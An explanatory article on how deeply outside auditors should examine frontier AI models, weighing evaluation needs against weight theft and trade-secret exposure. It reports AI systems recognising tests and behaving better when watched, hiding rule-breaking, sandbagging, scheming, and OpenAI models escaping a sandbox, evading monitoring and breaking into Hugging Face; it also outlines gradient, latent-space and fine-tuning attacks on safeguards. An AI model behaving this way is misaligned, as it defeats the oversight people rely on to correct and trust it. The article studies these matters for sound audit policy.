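# White-box AI audits and the risk of exposing model weights

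## What auditors ask to see and what could leak

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system or its developer by an outside private firm, university group or government institute. How much an audit can establish depends heavily on what the auditor can examine. Suppose two auditors want to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The first can only chat with it, so she writes messages in which the user mentions being conservative or liberal, compares the replies and reports any slant. If she finds none, she has learned little more than that her own messages did not bring one out. The second can read the numbers the model computes while it processes each message, and he trains a small classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably holds no information about the user's politics on which to base a slant. He can also retrain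 the model on a small set of new examples to see whether a suppressed habit comes back, and he can ask the engineers how they suppressed it.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, used the example of political pandering to show why auditors can draw stronger conclusions when they can see a model's internals. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced ("frontier") systems had worked almost entirely by sending prompts and reading replies. Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still found that outside evaluators often could not examine anything inside the model. Developers have a reason to withhold deeper access, because it could expose the model itself, or the methods behind it, to a competitor,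 a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

### The inside of a model

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights are the numbers that fix this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same between conversations. Activations are the intermediate results for one particular input, so they change with every message.

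Gradients measure how much a quantity, such as the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, would rise or fall if one of the numbers in the calculation changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights so that the model gives better answers. An auditor can instead keep the weights fixed and use gradients to change the input, step by step, until the model fails.

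Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small number of new examples, and it changes the weights. Auditors want to fine-tune models because safety training may hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A tester who can only send prompts might never learn that the ability was still there.

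### Five kinds of access

The first auditor had black-box access, which means she could choose the inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, or a selection of its activations. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues added two terms. With de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any white-box analysis indirectly, typically through an interface on the developer's servers, but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model and how people use it: source code, documentation, training data, internal test results, and help from staff.

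The same authors worked out which auditing techniques each kind of access permits. In condensed form:

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks transferred from another model, or found by search without gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
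| Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Latent-space attacks | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mechanistic interpretability | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of methods, training data and source code; tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

In a transferred attack, the auditor works out a harmful prompt on a model whose weights are public and then tries it on the closed one. A hybrid attack starts from the result of one method and refines it with another. A latent-space attack alters the model's activations instead of the text, which suits language models well because activations, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to trace which internal computations produce a behaviour. The grey-box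 column shows a common case, in which the auditor sees output probabilities. If the developer also released activations, the auditor could do some of the work further down the table.

In the table, de facto white-box access permits every technique that full white-box access permits, and differs only in the last row. If engineers can build it as defined, auditors won't need a copy of the weights to use any of these techniques. However, Casper and colleagues called designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once an open area of research. Outside-the-box access shares no row with the other kinds because it provides separate evidence. Its documents can help an auditor judge whether the developer's safety tests were any good, which the weights alone can't show, but they don't let the auditor attack the model.

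Auditors may ask for many kinds of information outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists architecture documents, logs of how the company allocated its computing power, incident reports, approval emails, board minutes, interviews with executives, attendance at meetings and casual conversations with employees. Charnock and colleagues sort such information by how much the developer discloses. For training data, the lowest level is a list of excluded topics and sources, while the highest includes the full data-cleaning procedure and controlled searches of the data.

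Papers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues don't include fine-tuning in ordinary grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, and call access white-box only if the auditor can also change the rule that scores the model during training. They class seeing the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box and include the training data in white-box access. An auditor described as having "grey-box access" may therefore have seen only the model's output probabilities, or may have fine-tuned the model.

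### Weights and trade secrets

Developers have two things to lose, and the first is the model's weights, which are a single, very large file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes them as the product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and accumulated improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model requires all of these resources, but a thief with the file needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, which is the plan of the model's layers, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time.

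The thief can then run and alter the model without restrictions, and the developer cannot revoke the copy, patch it or monitor its use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The defender's main advantage is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block. Most people who work with the model also never need to read the whole file.

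Trade secrets can be much smaller than model weights. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and at an AI developer much of it consists of training methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against espionage, so he had some reason to exaggerate, but security specialists describe the same problem. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how such knowledge leaks. It is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Participants thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current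 language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Such ideas are worth stealing. According to the same study, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen method can help build better models, possibly over several generations, but only for someone who already has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method's value also lasts only until rivals discover the same thing, which may take weeks or years.

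Anyone who holds the weights can learn something about the methods that produced them, but the two assets mostly need different protection. Although a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, it cannot confine a method that way if hundreds of employees need it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central recommendation for secrets is therefore compartmentalisation, which means limiting how much any one person knows.

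### Which access exposes which asset

Full white-box access exposes the weights directly. Any laptop or server that holds a copy for the auditor is one more place from which someone can steal it. The useful measure is weight exposure, which is the added chance that an unauthorised person copies the weights because a person, machine or channel was given access. The developer's own staff and servers already create some risk, and an auditor is responsible only for the increase.

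De facto white-box access lets auditors analyze a model without receiving a copy of its weights, though a carelessly designed interface could still let them reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues note that giving an auditor a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that products of weights and activations could allow reconstruction. For example, if an interface reports an activation of 0.5 and also reports that its product with some weight is 0.15, the auditor can divide to find that the weight is 0.3. A rule against releasing weights would not prevent this, because the interface never reports the weight itself.

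With grey-box access, design information tends to leak first. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from its output probabilities. Fine-tuning and direct tests of the safety filters produce working methods for getting past the safeguards. These methods would be useful to an attacker, even though they are neither weights nor trade secrets in the usual sense.

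Outside-the-box access exposes little of the weights but reveals trade secrets. An auditor who reads training documentation and interviews engineers learns things a competitor would pay for, and if she audits several companies, she may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to the next. A cap on outgoing data can stop a terabyte file from leaving, but it can't stop her from sharing what she remembers. Staff interviews may therefore be the most alarming request to someone worried about stolen methods, even though they seem the mildest to someone worried about stolen models. An embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, raises both worries.

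Black-box access also allows distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the model and supports export controls on chips, but three US security agencies later made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies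 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies state that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

None of these companies needed the weights. Distillation yields a different model that has learned some of the original's abilities, which is commercially valuable even though it is less than a copy. Any developer that sells access to its model has already accepted some exposure, on a far larger scale than an auditor's test prompts would add. But auditors sometimes receive black-box access that customers never get, which may include versions of the model without refusals or the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers. An auditor's logs of that reasoning would be worth guarding, since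 according to Anthropic, Moonshot AI was trying to extract and reconstruct this kind of reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

### The question in dispute

Every kind of access, then, exposes something. People disagree about whether developers and auditors can limit that exposure enough for the oversight to be worth the risk, and they give four main answers.

- Deep access is necessary, because, as Casper and colleagues argue, an auditor who sees only outputs will miss failures and cannot trace the ones she finds to their causes.
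- Deep access is too dangerous, because each additional person or machine is another way for an unrecoverable file or a very expensive idea to get out.
- Auditors can have the analysis without the copy, if their tests run inside systems that the developer controls and only limited results come out.
- Access is not what audits lack most, because even a complete view of the model is of little use to an auditor who lacks independence, time, sound methods or the freedom to publish.

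## The case for access to model internals and company records

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and argue the opposite. In their view, an auditor who sees only outputs can show that a model has a fault but can seldom show that it doesn't. The missing evidence is partly inside the model and partly in the company's records. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have since extended the argument. Both are auditors that would benefit from wider access, and three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo, so each step of the argument needs checking.

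### What a finite number of tests can show

To answer a question such as "does this model ever help someone build a weapon?", an auditor has to account for every input that anyone could type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens, and an audit might send a few million. One harmful answer is enough to prove that the failure exists, but if every answer is harmless, the auditor still doesn't know what the model will do with the next prompt. Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

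*The limits of black box evaluations* describes two imaginary models whose test results would badly mislead an evaluator about their abilities. The first is a look-up table containing only the correct answers to the test questions, so it passes but can do nothing else. The second detects test inputs and routes them to a harmless sub-model, so the test misses its dangerous ability.

Auditors usually generalize from their tests by assuming that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. If 10,000 such prompts produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for everyday errors, although a service with 100 million conversations a day could still fail 30,000 times a day at that rate. The assumption does not hold when someone chooses prompts to cause harm, or when the model responds differently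 to test prompts than to real ones.

Auditors must also choose which inputs to test, and their choices can mislead them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives the example of a system that must reject job applicants who lack a required PhD. An auditor can test every level of education because there are only a few. Gender is harder to test because a model may infer it from a combination of details, and swapping "he" for "she" changes only one of them. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases alone. A black-box auditor may also not know which part of a system she is testing. If a separate filter blocks a harmful reply, she sees a refusal and learns little about the model.

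### Searching from the inside

Gradients help an auditor choose which of the many possible inputs to test. Suppose an auditor wants to make a vision model misread an image of a million pixels. With only query access, the auditor can change one pixel at a time and compare the outputs, which takes about a million queries to learn which way to move every pixel. With gradients, the auditor gets all million directions from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating the same gradients.

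Since words can't change by small amounts, an auditor attacking a language model can use gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, test them, keep the best and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester is very unlikely to write them.

White-box access gives a smaller advantage in attacking language models than vision models. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods compete well with gradient attacks on language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on a public model, which outsiders can run without the developer's help. But when such an attack fails on the closed model, the auditor doesn't know whether that model is robust or just different from the public one. Access to the closed model's gradients would remove that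 doubt.

An auditor who can alter a model's activations can test internal states that she doesn't know how to produce with a prompt. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret passphrase. To trigger it with text, she would have to guess the passphrase. In a latent-space attack, she instead takes the activations h that an ordinary prompt produces at some layer and uses gradients to search for a small change d that makes the model misbehave when added to h. If no d up to a chosen size causes misbehaviour, then neither does any prompt whose activations at that layer are within that distance of h, including many prompts that nobody has thought of.

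Such a result would support a stronger assurance than any list of typed prompts. However, a gradient search can miss a harmful d, and a harmful d that it finds may not match any text that someone could type, which would make it a false alarm. Casper and colleagues cite studies to show that resistance to latent-space attacks indicates resistance to ordinary ones, but those studies used vision models.

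Fine-tuning a model on a few examples can reveal a hidden ability that it already had. If an auditor trains a model on 50 harmful examples and it then answers hundreds of different harmful questions in detail, it must have had most of that knowledge already. With 50,000 examples the inference would be much weaker, because the auditor might have taught the model the ability. METR's (2024) guidelines on drawing out a model's abilities take a similar approach to measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. The evaluator first tries some basic improvements, then sorts the remaining failures by whether more work would easily fix them.

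Auditors can also use fine-tuning to imitate what other people may do to the model later. Other people can fine-tune it if the weights leaked, as with the image generator Stable Diffusion, or if the developer released them, as Meta did with Llama 2. Customers can do the same if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In any of these situations, auditors who test the safeguards as shipped are testing something that a user can undo.

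### Reading a model's reasons

Auditors use the attacks described so far to look for faults. They can use interpretability to argue that a fault is absent, by showing that the model does the right thing for the right reason, as Apollo Research put it in a summary of Casper and colleagues' paper. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions.

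Casper and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. To test it, an auditor might collect 2,000 conversations, half with users who reveal that they are conservative and half with users who reveal that they are liberal. She records the model's activations for each conversation, trains a probe (a small classifier) on 1,500 of them to guess the user's politics, and tries it on the other 500. She scores the probe by its AUROC, where 1.0 means it separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

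If the activations hold no information about the user's politics, that is far better evidence that the replies don't depend on those politics than 2,000 balanced replies, which cover only the topics the auditor raised. Let P be the user's politics, h all the activations through which the conversation can affect the reply, and Y the reply. P can influence Y only through h, so I(P;Y) ≤ I(P;h), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If I(P;h) is zero, I(P;Y) must also be zero, so the reply can't depend on the user's politics on any topic.

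A failed probe shows only that this probe, with this training data, could not find the information. I(P;h) may still be above zero. Suppose the model stores politics in two activations, a and b, which match for conservatives and differ for liberals. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both groups, so neither is informative alone. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the two, has an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. But the product of a and b is +1 for conservatives and −1 for liberals, and later layers of the model can compute something equivalent. An auditor can try stronger probes, more layers and more varied conversations, and each further failure makes it more credible that the information is absent, without proving it.

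If a user states her politics and the chatbot can later repeat them when asked, the information must be somewhere in the activations, and a good enough probe will find it. An auditor therefore probably can't get a clean negative result from a capable chatbot in these conversations. A positive result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the information and never use it to slant a reply. To find out, the auditor has to change the stored information and see whether the replies change. Casper and colleagues make their claim conditional on the classifier's failure and call the available methods imperfect. Their example shows how strong the evidence from a negative result would be, but an auditor may rarely be able to get one.

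### Models that recognise a test

Since 2024, the argument has also rested on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently because of it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is a version of the imaginary model with the harmless sub-model, and auditors can't assume that its responses to test prompts represent its responses to real ones.

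Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, lists four recent models that speculated about being in a test: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, gave rates of evaluation awareness of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). Some models searched during tests for files with names like "grader.py". The two rates come from different models, so they don't show a change within one model, but they suggest how quickly the problem can appear.

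To see whether such thoughts affect behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that the model conceals, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required permission to read and edit the model's raw reasoning, but not access to its activations or weights.

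Apollo argues for access to activations because models can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic looked for this in its Claude Mythos Preview model, using probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that turns activations into text. It found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Later work with a related tool found unspoken awareness at a rate of 16%. These figures depend on the tool used to decode the activations, so they could be too high or too low. Even so, an auditor who reads only the model's written reasoning could miss most cases of test awareness.

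Auditors with access to a model's activations can also change them. For example, researchers can use activation steering to make a test seem more like real use to the model. They take the model's average activations on prompts that look like tests and subtract its average activations on prompts that look real. They then subtract a multiple of that difference from the model's activations while it works on a new test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased.

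It is hard to check whether steering works as intended, because nobody knows for certain whether a model is treating its situation as an evaluation or as real use. One solution is to train a model to behave in a visibly different way in each case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model towards real use made it add fewer type hints, which is good evidence that steering can shift a model's recognition of evaluations when the model has been trained to have it.

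In ordinary models the evidence is less clear. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that v may overlap with the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If so, subtracting v would weaken refusals directly, and the model would misbehave more even if its recognition of the test played no part. Intervening on individual neurons instead partly restored refusals while the model still said less about being tested, so some of the lost safety was probably not caused by the model failing to recognize the test.

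Different measures of evaluation awareness also disagree. In open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a significant correlation in only 1 of 15 comparisons between its measures, though signs of awareness remained when the researchers reworded the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models and concluded that no single number can measure evaluation awareness. However, it found that a probe built from simple pairs of prompts also worked on unfamiliar tests.

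When a model behaves well in a black-box test, either it behaves well in general or it recognised the test, and an auditor can't tell which from the outputs alone. More realistic tests make the second explanation less likely, but the auditor still can't tell whether they were realistic enough. Apollo goes further, saying that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The evidence doesn't support that claim, and the argument for access doesn't depend on it.

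*When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that checking a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, probably requires understanding its internal mechanisms, while behavioural tests are probably enough to measure its capabilities. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes those tests less reliable, because a model that detects a test could hide an ability as well as a goal.

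Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get at least the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the intermediate activations. If a developer steers its model away from evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent service. More generally, they should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. The evidence on refusals is a reason to provide activations as well as a ready-made steering service. With a service that subtracts one fixed direction, an auditor could repeat the developer's experiment but could not try other directions to check whether the effect came from evaluation awareness.

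### Risks that a finished model does not show

An auditor with all of a model's weights and unlimited time still could not see how the company made the model or what employees do with it. Casper and colleagues give several reasons to examine company records as well. An auditor who learns that a narrow group of people wrote or rated the training examples knows which biases to test for. If she can read the developer's own test results, she can spend her time on what the developer left out. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Records also show what a company did after it discovered a problem, which helps an auditor tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

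Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) extends this argument to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The final version of a scheming model would escape detection if it chose well when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict its behavior in other circumstances. Earlier versions might have been clumsier, or their reasoning easier to understand. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and to inspect the training data and the tasks on which the model earned rewards.

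Apollo also wants auditors to review the developer's decisions. Engineers who notice alarming statements in a model's reasoning might respond by training it on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough rounds the company may have taught the model to keep its reasoning presentable whatever it goes on to do. An auditor could not tell from the final weights how often this happened, but could from a log of decisions. Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It argues for independent review during training as a precaution, because early signs of scheming could plausibly disappear by the end.

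The argument based on companies' internal use of models has firmer evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their restricted environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models' awareness of being tested undermines the results.

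A check just before release can't prevent harm that occurs before the check. An outsider working inside OpenAI might not have prevented the break-in either, but outsiders have found relevant faults at AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR discovered at Anthropic. Changing a single setting caused the company's system to misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. The fault was in the company's infrastructure, so examining the model's weights would not have revealed it.

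### What embedded evaluators would check

By September 2026, several heads of AI companies had publicly supported placing outside evaluators inside their firms, and debate turned to the terms of those placements. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Under their proposal, a developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it should share with the evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data. It also calls for independence, a range of evaluators, openness about methods and findings, and protection from retaliation. Casper signed it, as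 did a member of METR's policy staff in a personal capacity.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims about their models, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim and publish their assessment. Apollo warns that even embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

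For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Each claim calls for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward signals and records of changes made during training |
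| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | The model itself, with its reasoning and activations and the means to alter them |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of what AI agents did inside the company, and the systems that monitor them |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Raw reasoning, and tests of whether it reflects what the model goes on to do |

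Apollo is first trying this approach in a pilot at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months there examining the same four areas, under agreed limits on access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This matters because, according to Casper and colleagues, nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

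Company records are especially useful for checking the claim about internal use, because what the model did inside the company during a given period is a finite set of actions. If the logs are complete, evaluators can in principle search all of them, though they or their tools might still fail to recognise an attempt at subversion. A claim about a model's tendencies covers every input it could ever receive, so evaluators can test only some of the relevant cases, however deep their access.

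## The case for keeping outsiders away from weights and trade secrets

Developers rarely object to outside testing as such. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as critical to AI safety, and in September 2026 the company published principles for the outsiders who carry them out. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and review its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. But it proposes grey-box access for testing safeguards, and developers would get time to fix faults before publication and could request redactions. The narrower objection is that outsiders should see only what a particular question requires and should not hold the weights at all.

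### A theft that nobody can reverse

A developer cannot patch or recall stolen weights, and a thief can fine-tune away the model's refusals, so a single theft defeats every safeguard. This danger exists even if the model isn't on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the storage of the company's most advanced models as a possible source of severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

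The loss would be greater now than when RAND wrote about weight security in 2024, because models have become much better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months working with a security firm to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Until April, no model had beaten even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

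The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a thief could also do, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do with the models than to what an ordinary customer could. The test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

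Such skills also make it easier to steal weights. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported the view of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. By that September, however, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches, which software makers had been issuing at record rates for months. AI developers can also use their newest models to test their own security before anyone else has them, an advantage most defenders lack.

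The theft of a model's weights can't be undone, which makes the loss larger but doesn't make an audit more likely to cause it. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of damage. If an audit adds a 1% chance of theft, its expected cost is $100 million, which would be very hard to justify. If it adds a one-in-a-million chance, the expected cost is $10,000, which is probably less than the auditors' pay. Keeping auditors out can also lead to irreversible harm, because a model can do damage without its weights being stolen. OpenAI still had the weights when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

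### Every extra person, machine and channel

An attacker needs only one way in to steal the weights, so a developer has reason to keep the number of ways small. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), which the US government agency NTIA wrote after a public consultation, accepts this reasoning. It warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and it recommends that developers vet and monitor researchers and limit what they can reach.

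Developers restrict their own employees as well. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required a second person to authorise access to model weights. That month, it also revised its safety policy so that this level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already have, or can obtain, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. A company that doesn't promise to stop such insiders from stealing the weights has a good reason not to give outsiders the same access.

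In a simple model of the risk, let p be the chance that, in a given year, someone bribes, blackmails or hacks a particular person with access and obtains the weights. If n people have access and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 employees and p at 1 in 5,000, that is about 1.0% a year. Adding ten auditors who are as hard to compromise as the employees would raise it to about 1.2%. If each auditor is instead ten times easier to compromise, perhaps because she works on a poorly protected laptop, the total rises to about 3.0%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the auditors' security can matter much more than their number. Determining which case is more realistic requires evidence from actual attacks.

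An auditor can also become a target without holding any weights. From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards off. Anyone who had taken over AISI's connection during the test could have used the model's hacking skills until the connection closed. In October, AISI had published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress changes the risks for all organisations. These include auditing organisations, which are often small.

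The risk of theft is also a reason to test more deeply. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, told the US consultation that auditors should be able to simulate the access someone would have after stealing the model. Otherwise a developer may protect its weights without knowing how much harm a thief could do with them. Auditors don't need to take a copy of the weights away to run this simulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises, and Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded work can combine deeper access with stronger security controls than testing from outside.

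### What trade-secret law requires

Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed term, but the owner can lose the protection by being careless with the secret. A patent protects an invention even though the patent office publishes it.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, requires that the information have commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it have taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret. The information also must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with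 that kind of information.

An audit could weaken a developer's legal position even if the auditor leaks nothing. Suppose an engineer takes a training method to a rival, and her former employer sues. The employer has to show that it took reasonable measures to protect the method. The rival's lawyers argue that it didn't treat the method as a secret, because a dozen outside researchers could read documents describing it without signing a confidentiality agreement. If the court agrees, the employer loses its claim against the engineer. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it.

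Developers therefore impose duties on nearly everyone who has access to their information. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to screen staff who will handle its data, where the law allows, train them every year and bind them to confidentiality. Google raised a similar concern about regulation in July 2025, when it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could chill the development and use of AI models in Europe.

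The legal argument supports making auditors sign confidentiality agreements, but it is a poor reason to exclude them. Both definitions require reasonable protection, not total secrecy, and companies routinely show secrets to lawyers, accountants and suppliers without losing their rights. A statute can impose the same duty of confidentiality on government auditors. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the authorities that apply it to protect trade secrets, including source code. The law's practical limits do support the developers' case. A court can order a rival to stop using a stolen method and to pay damages, but it can do little against a foreign intelligence service, and it can't make people forget what they have learned.

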